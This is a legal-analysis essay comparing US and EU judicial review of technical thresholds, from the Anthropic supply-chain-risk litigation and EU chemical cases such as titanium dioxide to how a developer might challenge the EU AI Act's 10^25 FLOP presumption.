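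Lin also held that Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic was a final action, even though it was informal. That holding would help a developer whose "voluntary" duties came with threats. Judges normally consider only the administrative record, but Lin also considered an Anthropic employee's account of how the company's models work, because the record didn't cover that. A developer that disputed a test score might ask a court to consider similar evidence.

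The D.C. Circuit reviewed the label under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

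On September 25 the court upheld the label two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority treated balancing the risks of new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility and found no breach of the statute or the Constitution. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

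Neither court reviewed a test result or a threshold. The D.C. Circuit's ruling comes closer to deferring to a technical judgment, and government lawyers will cite it if anyone challenges an AI designation. But the case concerned what the military puts in its own systems, and a customer can reasonably refuse software for being unpredictable without measuring how unpredictable it is. An agency that restricts what a company may offer to everyone else would normally need statutory authority and evidence about the particular model.

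Lin's ruling would most help a developer that could show that officials chose the outcome before writing the justification. An official prepared the four-page memorandum justifying Anthropic's label one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. If the NSA director designated an untested model soon after a public quarrel with its developer, a court might reject the designation without considering the benchmark.

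### Ninety minutes in June

The government has also restricted models without a published threshold. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally limit what foreign people and countries can receive, but Protect Democracy alleges that this directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access within 90 minutes. It adds that the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model. A small group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted all controls on June 30.

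Ten days before the directive, Trump had stated that section 3 of his order did not authorize mandatory licensing. That disclaimer covered only section 3, and the bureau relied on a different power. The deadline for the classified threshold was still seven weeks away.

Acting on one model at a time lets officials examine what the model actually does without having to predict where danger begins for every future model. But other developers cannot tell whether their own models would be treated the same way, and a court has no standard to apply. Anthropic had no published cutoff to cite, whereas Rockland County could at least cite one that an EPA office had used.

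The APA does not allow arbitrary-and-capricious review of export controls, so Anthropic's best claim would probably have been that it deserved notice and a hearing before the controls were imposed. Lin accepted that claim about the supply chain label because the government had shown no urgency. In June the government could have argued that a model with advanced hacking skills was already in public use and that every day of delay was dangerous. Urgency is more plausible there than in a contract dispute, though officials would still have needed evidence about these two models. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they would probably have ended before a court could rule.

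## How EU courts look for a manifest error

In the European Union, two courts in Luxembourg review numbers that rest on complex science. The General Court hears direct challenges to the European Commission's rules and decisions. The Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law and also answers national judges who ask whether an EU law is valid. Both courts look for a "manifest error of assessment". Since 1991, the judges have developed checks that let them strike down a number for much subtler faults than the glaring mistake this phrase suggests.

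### From a microscope to a merger

The first of these cases was about customs duty on an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. EU law exempted the microscope from duty if no European manufacturer made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission followed the opinion of a group of experts, as it always did in such cases, and decided that a Philips model was equivalent.

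In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid without saying which microscope was better. It reasoned that procedure matters more when an authority has wide room for technical judgment. The authority must examine every relevant aspect carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of these properly. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough chemistry, biology or geography to judge what the university needed, and the university never had a chance to explain its needs to them. The decision also gave hardly any reasons.

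*Tetra Laval* (2005) added checks on the evidence. Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines that produce plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger because it predicted that drinks companies would move to plastic and that Tetra would use its hold over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines. The General Court found the forecast of growth in plastic poorly supported, and the Court of Justice agreed. It told judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. It also said the quality of the evidence matters especially when a prediction depends on chains of cause and effect that are "dimly discernible".

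Suppose an authority sets an exposure limit of 5 ppm, citing a study of workers that it says found harm at 6 ppm. A court would ask whether the study reported harm at that level, whether its measurements were sound and whether the authority had ignored a later study of the same workers. If the study had used mice instead, the court would also ask how the authority extrapolated the results to people. In either case, it would not consider whether a limit of 4 ppm would have been wiser.

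Judges now apply these checks to chemicals and medicines as well as mergers. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* treats them as parts of a single "duty of care" that authorities owe when they assess complex facts.

### How much evidence caution needs

The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which lets an authority act against a risk before science has proved it. The courts also apply the principle to public health. In a case about animal feed, the judges required an authority to have some evidence before relying on the principle. Without that requirement, it could excuse almost any limit.

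In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the use of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make farm animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, which would make a related human medicine less effective. Pfizer, the only producer, had support from an opinion by the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, a country that had already banned the drug.

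In *Pfizer* (2002), the General Court upheld the Council's ban. It held that EU institutions may depart from their scientists' advice if they give specific reasons of a comparable scientific standard, and accepted that the Council had done so, partly by relying on findings in the committee's own opinion. The court also held that an authority taking precautions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, or insist on zero risk. But the authority need not wait for conclusive proof if the available data adequately support its concern.

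*Gowan* (2010) applied this to a set of limits. The EU had approved the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and for a short list of crops, because scientists suspected that it disrupted hormones. Its manufacturer objected that the official assessment had been largely favourable. The Court of Justice held that the authority must first identify the possible harm and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the results are still inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materializes, the authority may then impose restrictions that are objective and non-discriminatory. The Court upheld the restrictions on fenarimol because scientists had not yet agreed on how to assess hormonal effects.

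These rulings establish when an authority may act but give much less guidance on which number it should choose. That choice became the issue in a case about petrol.

### Manganese in petrol

MMT is an additive that contains manganese and raises petrol's octane rating. A 2009 directive limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The Commission had not proposed a limit; the European Parliament and the Council added one during their negotiations.

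Afton, which made MMT, argued in London's High Court that the legislators had no proper evidence of harm and that the limits amounted to a ban. The High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the limits were valid, and in *Afton Chemical* (2010) it upheld both. The studies conflicted on whether MMT harmed health or damaged cars' emission controls. The legislators had considered evidence from both sides, and the Court of Justice accepted that enough uncertainty remained to justify precaution.

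The Court did not require a calculation showing how the legislators arrived at 6 or 2. The limits were easier to defend because they were provisional. The directive required the Commission to develop a test method for metallic fuel additives, and the legislators would then revise the limit in light of the results. They could cut it to zero or raise it, but only if the risk assessment justified the change. The numbers may have been no better derived than the chromium limit in *Leather Industries*, but the evidence on MMT was at least mixed.

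*Afton* also shows a large difference from US law. The Court of Justice applied the manifest-error test, which is stricter than rational-basis review, to the EU's own legislature. The judges gave the legislature broad discretion, as the General Court did in *Amazon v Commission* (2025) over a threshold of 45 million users for online platforms. But they required the legislature to be able to show that it had actually exercised its discretion, by taking all the relevant factors into account. That requirement didn't help Afton, but the makers of a white pigment won a case with it fifteen years later.

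### Titanium dioxide in a rat's lung

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and toys. In 2016 France's food and workplace safety agency proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) preferred a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission adopted the weaker category in 2019 through a delegated regulation, a general measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. The classification covered powder in which at least 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the classification in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

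Both courts decided the case on whether the Commission had reliable evidence that the powder causes cancer at all, and neither ruled on the 1% or the 10-micrometre threshold.

ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017) relied mainly on two experiments in which rats breathed the dust for two years. In the first, published in 1985, tumours increased only at 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air, a very high dose. In the second, published by Heinrich and colleagues in 1995, female rats breathed much finer particles at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre. Of 100 exposed rats, 13 developed a malignant tumour called an adenocarcinoma, compared with 1 of 217 unexposed rats.

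Critics of such experiments say that almost any dust may cause tumours in a rat if there is enough of it to stop the lungs from cleaning themselves. Cells called macrophages normally swallow dust and carry it away. The toxicologist Paul Morrow proposed that these cells slow down when dust fills about 6% of their volume and nearly stop at about 60%. He estimated their total volume in a rat's lungs at about 25 cubic millimetres, so the 60% level is about 15 cubic millimetres of dust.

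The committee used Morrow's figures to check whether the two experiments had overloaded the lungs. Solid titanium dioxide weighs 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre, so it takes about 65 milligrams to fill 15 cubic millimetres. The rats in the first experiment had 665 milligrams in their lungs at the highest dose, about ten times that amount. The rats in the Heinrich study had about 40 milligrams:

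40 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 9.3 cubic millimetres

9.3 ÷ 25 ≈ 37%

The committee rounded this to 40%, below the level at which the lungs nearly stop clearing dust, and accepted the study as reliable.

But 4.3 is the density of a solid particle. The particles in the Heinrich study were only 15 to 40 nanometres across, and particles that small cling together in clumps with gaps between them. A clump takes up more room in a cell than its weight suggests. The effect on the calculation depends on how much of each clump is empty:

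| Empty space in the clumps | Effective density (mg per mm³) | Volume of 40 mg (mm³) | Share of macrophages' volume filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the committee's assumption) | 4.3 | 9.3 | 37% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 12.4 | 50% |
| 38% | 2.7 | 15.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 18.6 | 74% |

If the clumps were more than about 38% empty, the Heinrich study would have the same problem as the high dose in the first experiment. That is a reasonable assumption, since equal-sized balls poured into a jar leave roughly 40% of the space empty.

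Earlier in its opinion, the committee had used clumping to explain why very fine particles behave like larger ones in the air. But it did not mention clumping when it calculated the volume of dust in the lungs.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It held that the committee had made a manifest error in accepting the study, and that the Commission had repeated the error by relying on the committee. *The General Court annuals the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the court's press release, gives as a second ground that the law allows this classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. In the General Court's view, the tumours came from the quantity of dust in the lungs rather than the substance itself.

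### Who decides the density

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment in an independent, non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) sets out her reasoning. Ćapeta thought the committee had considered clumping and still chosen the standard density, and that the General Court had simply disagreed with the choice. She wrote that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". In her view, they could still annul a choice that was "scientifically impossible", but a poor explanation did not prove that the committee had overlooked something.

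Kila, a lawyer at Fieldfisher, reasonably objects that hardly anyone could prove a choice scientifically impossible. A density of 4.3 is possible for clumps with no gaps, so under Ćapeta's test the committee could have used that figure without considering whether such clumps exist.

On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment but corrected the General Court's reasoning. Its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), says that the General Court was not entitled to decide whether the density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But the committee had to take clumping into account when it chose the value, and nothing in its opinion showed that it had. According to Kila, the Court added that scientific uncertainty did not relieve the committee of this duty.

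Another argument on appeal was that the General Court had treated one study as decisive, when the law requires weighing all the evidence together. The Court of Justice saw no conflict, because an authority that weighs all the evidence may still give one study the most weight. The committee's own wording showed that the Morrow calculation had been decisive in its acceptance of the Heinrich study.

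Because of that wording, the committee lost a possible defence. It might have argued that results from even badly overloaded rats are relevant to people. It had doubted whether scientists generally accepted Morrow's theory, and had noted that some coal miners had up to 20 milligrams of dust per gram of lung, an amount that rats reach only when their lungs have almost stopped clearing it. But it had relied on the 40% figure to accept the study, and the judges held it to that reasoning.

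The Court of Justice did not decide what "intrinsic property" means, because the density point was enough to settle the case. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented the pigment's manufacturers, says the General Court's interpretation "remains valid and fully into effect". That is a generous reading, since the General Court added the passage only for completeness. Ćapeta would have interpreted the phrase broadly enough to cover dangers from a substance's physical form.

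### Light review or searching review

The two judgments have drawn criticism from opposite sides. After the 2022 judgment, Weimer and Morvillo argued in *Out of balance* that the General Court had overstepped the limits of its review. They argue that the EU courts are not a "super-expert" and should return to a more deferential approach.

Bailleux, a legal scholar, thinks that both courts were right to examine the science and that the Court of Justice should have admitted it was doing so. The Court holds that judges may correct a committee for ignoring a factor but not for weighing it wrongly. Bailleux replies that calling clumping a relevant factor already requires a scientific judgment that it affects the result. He also thinks the Court of Justice misdescribed the ruling it was correcting. The General Court had said only that the committee could not presume the standard density, which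 is nearly the same as saying that it should have considered clumping.

The distinction still affects what an authority may do next, although Bailleux is persuasive on the logic. If judges could rule that 4.3 was the wrong density, the committee would have to use another. Under the 2025 ruling, it could use 4.3 again if it justified the figure, for example with evidence that clumps pack down tightly inside a cell. Altius, a law firm, calls this negative review in *Titanium dioxide* (2025), meaning that judges may identify an error but not supply the correct answer. It concedes that the line is subtle, since judges often find an error by thinking about what the right answer would be.

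Bailleux proposes a simpler test, under which judges should call an error manifest if it defies logic or departs from mainstream science, and should leave genuine scientific controversies to the experts. An earlier case about coal tar pitch, a residue of coal processing, would be easy under this test. The Commission had classified the pitch as toxic to aquatic life by assuming that certain toxic components, which made up 9.2% of it, would all dissolve in water. The Commission's own file showed that at most 0.0014% of the pitch dissolves, so the assumption was too high by a factor of more than 6,500. Fieldfisher's *EU court partially annuls classification of coal tar pitch* reports that the Commission could not give a convincing answer when the General Court asked where it had taken the low solubility into account. The Court of Justice upheld the partial annulment in 2017.

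The titanium dioxide case is harder to classify. Everyone agreed that the particles clump, but not on which density to use as a result. Under Bailleux's test, judges could fault the committee for saying nothing about clumping, but probably could not choose the density themselves. The Court of Justice did something close to this, though Bailleux would describe it more candidly than the Court did.

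Krajewski, writing before the 2025 ruling, is less confident that generalist judges can tell a diligent assessment from a careless one. He shares Gersen and Vermeule's point about knowledge that experts cannot easily explain, and adds that a long judgment is not necessarily thorough. He also notes that, because of the rules on who may sue, the EU courts hear scientific arguments mostly from regulated industries. The parties listed in the General Court's titanium dioxide judgment fit this pattern. Dozens of companies and trade groups took part on one side, while five governments, ECHA, the Parliament and the Council supported the Commission on the other. No health or environmental group is listed.

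Krajewski would put more effort into opening up the process before a case reaches court. ECHA already has a board of appeal that includes both scientists and lawyers, which he considers one of the more successful experiments of its kind. But an appeals board cannot help much if its members lack expertise in the relevant field, as the Commission's advisers did in the case involving the university in Munich.

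### How this compares with hard-look review

EU courts judge a measure by the facts and knowledge that existed when the authority adopted it, so the authority, like a US agency, cannot defend a threshold with later research. But EU courts can look beyond the administrative record, and a challenger may submit an expert report to show that the authority made a mistake at the time.

Even so, a company should present its arguments and evidence early. In 2018 ECHA's committee concluded that the fungicide mancozeb should be classified as toxic to reproduction. *UPL Europe and Indofil Industries (Netherlands) v Commission* (2025) records that when the manufacturers protested, ECHA said it would reopen the question only for new arguments and new scientific evidence.

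**Reasons.** Unlike US agencies, EU authorities have no general duty to answer public comments, although particular laws require consultation, and ECHA received 514 comments on titanium dioxide. The treaties require every legal act to state its reasons, but the courts accept a fairly short statement for a general rule. They then examine the scientific opinion the authority relied on.

EU and US courts can reach much the same result. The committee did not address clumping, much as the agency in *State Farm* did not address airbags. A US court would probably have sent the classification back too if someone had raised clumping during the comment period, but it might have been less demanding if nobody had.

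US and EU law differ most on precaution. In the US, Congress generally has to call for it, while in the EU the treaties themselves provide for it. If *Gowan* had governed the benzene case, OSHA could have argued that benzene was known to cause leukemia, that studies at low levels were inconclusive and that the possible harm was grave. OSHA would still have needed a comprehensive assessment of the evidence, which it had not made.

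US and EU courts differ even more on fisheries. In the *Maine Lobstermen's* case, Judge Ginsburg ruled that US officials deciding whether to restrict a fishery could not give whales the benefit of the doubt when the science was uncertain. In *Waddenzee* (2004), which concerned mechanical cockle fishing in a protected Dutch sea, the Court of Justice held that officials could allow the fishing only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that it would leave the site unharmed.

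However, the precautionary principle does not excuse a calculation error. The Commission was trying to protect people from cancer, but it still lost because of an error about the density of dust. The law on chemical classification requires reliable and acceptable studies, and an authority cannot use the precautionary principle to avoid checking whether it has them.

When EU courts find a measure unlawful, they declare it void, normally as if it had never existed. They have no exact equivalent of remand without vacatur, but two rules can have a similar effect.

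A General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. Companies had until October 1, 2021 to adapt to the titanium dioxide classification, according to *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025). They therefore had to label the powder as a suspected carcinogen for almost four years, and for most of that time they had already won in the General Court.

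The courts can also keep an unlawful measure in force while the authority replaces it. The EU legislature had limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but the Commission allowed new models to emit 2.1 times as much in road tests:

80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometre

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen the legislature's limit. The court nevertheless left the higher figure in force for up to 12 months. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

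## Testing the EU AI Act's compute threshold

EU legislators wrote the threshold of 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act, and EU courts very rarely strike down a number that the legislature chose. A developer could more easily challenge a decision by the European Commission, which judges whether a developer has shown that its model is safe despite its size and can also change the threshold. In 2025 Amazon and Zalando lost challenges to a similar threshold for online platforms, and their cases are the best guide to how a court would treat an AI developer.

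### How the presumption works

Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the version of the law given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model in this class must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, among other duties.

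The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer adds up the compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
3. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks.
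4. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified it about. It can designate models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. A developer whose model is designated under those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 does not expressly offer reassessment to a developer whose rebuttal failed.

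Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model. Under Article 52, the developer must present its rebuttal with the notification, when it would have no test results to show that the model is harmless. The article does not specify whether the developer can add evidence later, but a court would probably expect the Commission to consider results that arrived before the Commission decided.

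The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. An unofficial website reports that the Commission designated some models in May 2026, but the Commission's own explanations of Articles 51 and 52 name none, so that claim needs confirmation. The presumption applies without a designation, so the class could include models even if the Commission has designated none.

### The update that has not arrived

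Article 51 says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, based on an internal note, that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. In July, the legislature amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) but kept the threshold at 10^25.

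There was no public sign of a new figure by early December. Once the Commission adopts one, the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. A figure adopted in early December would therefore probably not apply before March 2027.

The Act does not clearly say which way the number should move. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, but the class is meant for models that match the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model at the threshold used

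10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2%

of that amount. The study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended a threshold of 10^26.

A government that wanted an update could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a deadline to define which chemicals disrupt hormones. Article 51 sets no date, so the government would have to prove that an update had become "necessary" and that the Commission had no good reason to wait. A company would find this harder, because private parties can generally bring such a case only over acts that would concern them directly and individually.

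### Three ways into court

Article 263 of the EU treaty (TFEU) governs direct challenges to EU acts, and Article 277 lets a party attack a general rule while challenging a decision based on it, which lawyers call a plea of illegality. They give a developer three possible challenges:

| Challenge | Who may bring it | Deadline | What the court asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action against a delegated act that changes 10^25 | A company that the act directly concerns, if the act needs no implementing measures; any EU government, the Parliament or the Council | About two months and 24 days after publication | Did the Commission exceed its powers, or make a manifest error? |
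| Action against a rejected rebuttal or a designation | The developer that received the decision | Two months and ten days after notification | Did the Commission follow a fair procedure, give reasons and avoid a manifest error? |
| Plea of illegality against 10^25 itself | A party challenging a decision based on the number | None for the plea, but the challenge to the decision must be on time | Was the legislature's choice manifestly inappropriate? |

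The treaty allows two months to sue, and the courts' rules add ten days for distance and another 14 when the time runs from publication. Amazon seems to have used all of its time. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Amazon lawsuit against European Commission* reports that the Commission designated Amazon's store on April 25, 2023, and that the company sued on July 5.

A developer cannot simply sue over the AI Act. The deadline passed in October 2024, and a company challenging a law made by the legislature must also show that the law concerns it both directly and "individually". The Court of Justice has interpreted "individually" very narrowly since 1963, when it rejected a German clementine importer's case because anyone could go into the same business. A developer would probably fail for the same reason, since anyone with enough money can train a large model.

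The test is easier to meet for a delegated act. Since 2009 a company has needed to show only direct concern, provided the act applies to it without further measures. Direct concern means that the act itself changes the company's legal position. Three cities won a case about diesel cars, but a court later held that they did not meet this condition.

### Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the Commission for letting new diesel cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in road tests, although the legislature had set the limit at 80. The Commission said manufacturers needed time to adapt and that portable measuring equipment was less accurate.

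The cities first had to explain how a rule for carmakers affected their own legal position. They pointed to an EU directive that stopped authorities from restricting the circulation of vehicles that met EU standards. They argued that if a car emitting 168 milligrams met the standard, a city could no longer ban it for polluting too much.

The General Court accepted this in December 2018 and then ruled for the cities, because the 80-milligram limit was an essential part of the legislature's law and so the Commission could not loosen it. The court did not have to decide how much nitrogen oxide is safe or how inaccurate the equipment was.

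Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice held that the directive mainly protected the sale and registration of approved vehicles, and did not stop a city from restricting traffic to protect its air. The Commission's figures therefore did not change the cities' powers. The Court overturned the 2018 judgment and dismissed the cities' case without deciding whether the Commission had been entitled to loosen the limit.

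The ruling gave the cities some comfort by confirming that they could keep polluting cars out. But the Commission's number stayed in place, even though a court had found it unlawful, because the cities were not entitled to challenge it. France, Belgium or Spain could have brought the same claim without showing that the number affected their own legal position.

An AI safety group would face the same obstacle if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26. The change would relieve some developers of duties, but it would not alter the group's rights or obligations. The group would also struggle in a US court, although there it could at least try to calculate the added risk to its members.

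### Amazon and the 45 million users

The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. These "very large" platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits, publish a searchable archive of their advertisements and offer recommendations not based on a user's profile. Amazon agreed that its store had more than 45 million users but challenged the designation, arguing that the threshold was unlawful for online marketplaces because they did not pose the risks the law was meant to address.

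The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) first considered whether Amazon could make this argument. The Commission said Amazon was really attacking the duties, which in its view had no direct connection with the decision to designate the company. The court disagreed because the designation applied the 45-million threshold, so if the threshold was unlawful, the designation would be invalid too. A party may raise a plea of illegality against any general rule that is directly connected in this way to the decision it is challenging, even after the deadline for challenging the rule itself has passed.

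Amazon then lost on every point of substance. The court agreed that the duties interfered with its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But the legislature had made political, economic and social choices that involved complex assessments, so the court would intervene only if the result was "manifestly inappropriate". It rejected Amazon's main arguments as follows:

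- **Marketplaces are not a system.** Amazon said that banks can bring each other down, while marketplaces are independent and so cannot pose "systemic" risks. The court answered that the law is concerned with risks to society as a whole, which a single platform can create if it reaches enough people.
- **Small marketplaces are worse.** Amazon said that illegal goods are more common on small sites. The court replied that a site with 45 million users can expose far more people to them, even if its checks have worked well so far.
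- **The legislature could have used a gentler test.** Amazon proposed criteria that looked at each platform's effects, or a presumption that a platform could rebut. The court said that case-by-case assessment would be slower and more expensive, and that the existence of a less restrictive option was not enough to make the law unlawful.
- **Compliance costs too much.** Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it gave an estimate of what the changes to its computer systems would cost. The court added that consumer protection can justify even heavy costs.

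Amazon also complained that a platform used by most people in one small country would escape the duties. For example, a site with eight million users in a country of ten million might affect that country's elections more than Amazon's store does. The court said that such a platform was less likely to create a risk for the EU as a whole. It did not require evidence that the danger changes at 45 million users, or a reason for choosing 10% of the population over 8% or 12%.

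Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, considers this light review at least as important as the ruling on the word "systemic". He compares it with EU financial regulation, where legislators impose extra duties on the largest firms before any harm occurs, and courts also give those legislators wide discretion. The court rejected Amazon's own comparison with banks, but he thinks the broader comparison still holds.

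Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. The Commission appealed even though it won the case, because it thinks the judges should not have allowed the plea of illegality, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). No ruling on either appeal had been reported by early December. If the Commission succeeds, companies may find it harder to use a decision about their status to challenge the duties that follow from it.

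### Counting users and counting FLOP

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed the Commission's count of more than 83 million users. It sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs on the same website, but only hosting other sellers makes it an online platform. Based on those sellers' share of sales, Zalando said that only about 30 million users should count, which would have put it well below the threshold.

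Zalando's website often showed the same product page whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The company therefore could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen information from other sellers. The General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it, according to the CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025).

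Platforms have some freedom in how they count users. They may leave out very short visits, for example, and Zalando ignored those under ten seconds. But Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* concludes that a company that cannot tell which users to count must in effect overestimate.

The same reasoning could apply to training compute. Suppose a developer uses 1.4 × 10^25 operations to train a model and run some unrelated experiments. The developer says the model accounts for 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but it has no separate records. The Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all 1.4 × 10^25. A developer that expects to finish near the threshold should therefore keep separate records of each model's training compute.

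Zalando appealed in November 2025. It argues, among other things, that the court wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). The appeal was still listed as pending in mid-2026. If Zalando wins on the burden of proof, the Commission may need its own evidence of how an AI developer used its computers.

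A week after *Zalando*, the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the annual fees that Meta and TikTok pay as very large platforms. The Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the decisions themselves, although the law required a delegated act. The court kept the decisions' effects in place for up to 12 months. The Commission would take a similar risk if it announced a new AI threshold in guidelines, which are quicker to adopt than a delegated act.

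### A plea against 10^25

A developer that wants to attack the original number first needs a decision to challenge. Amazon had one because the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to designate each very large platform. The AI Act's presumption takes effect without a decision, so a developer that notifies its model and accepts the duties may never receive one. It could instead submit a rebuttal and, if the Commission rejects it, raise the plea in a challenge to that rejection. A designation based on test results or the number of users would be less useful, because it might not depend on 10^25.

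The plea would then probably fail. The developer could not win by arguing that AI models do not form a system, since Amazon lost that argument. A better argument would be that compute is a poor guide to danger, citing GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its weaker predecessor. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and EU courts normally judge a law by what the legislature knew when it adopted the law. The legislature adopted the Act in 2024, when a training run above 10^25 FLOP was still a reasonable sign that a model was among the most advanced.

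The AI Act's threshold is also easier to defend than the one Amazon challenged. Amazon argued that the legislature should have let platforms rebut that threshold, and the AI Act lets developers rebut its own. The Act also requires the Commission to keep the number up to date. A court could answer almost any complaint about an outdated or badly fitting number by telling the developer to use the rebuttal, or by blaming the Commission's delay in updating the number.

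### A challenge to a rejected rebuttal

A developer would do best to challenge the Commission's decision on the developer's own model. The developer has standing because the decision is addressed to it, and it can rely on current evidence about that model without showing that the whole threshold is unreasonable. The court would check the Commission's evidence and reasoning as it did in the titanium dioxide case, which the Commission lost on those grounds.

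Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company shows that the model completes 12 of 100 hacking tasks, while the leading models complete about 70, and that it does equally badly on tests of biological and chemical knowledge. If the Commission replies only that models of this size are generally capable, the company should win, because the decision under Article 52 depends on the model's specific characteristics. But if the Commission replies that the company tested a version with restricted skills, and that users can easily remove the restriction, a court would probably defer to the Commission's judgment.

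The developer still has the burden of proof, and under the Act it should succeed only "exceptionally". The drafters took this wording almost directly from the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that the largest platforms are "gatekeepers". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried to rebut that presumption by arguing that most of its market value came from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to larger rivals. In 2024 the General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of these arguments, though it found some errors in the Commission's reasoning. However, the Digital Markets Act requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act does not use that word for rebuttals, so a developer could reasonably argue that it has less to prove.

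The word "exceptionally" will also become harder to apply if the threshold stays at 10^25. Epoch AI forecasts that more than 100 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and most of them will not be among the most advanced. Rebuttals would become routine if the Commission accepted one for every model clearly behind the leaders. But if it rejected them because they were supposed to be rare, it would keep in the class models that do not meet the Act's definition.

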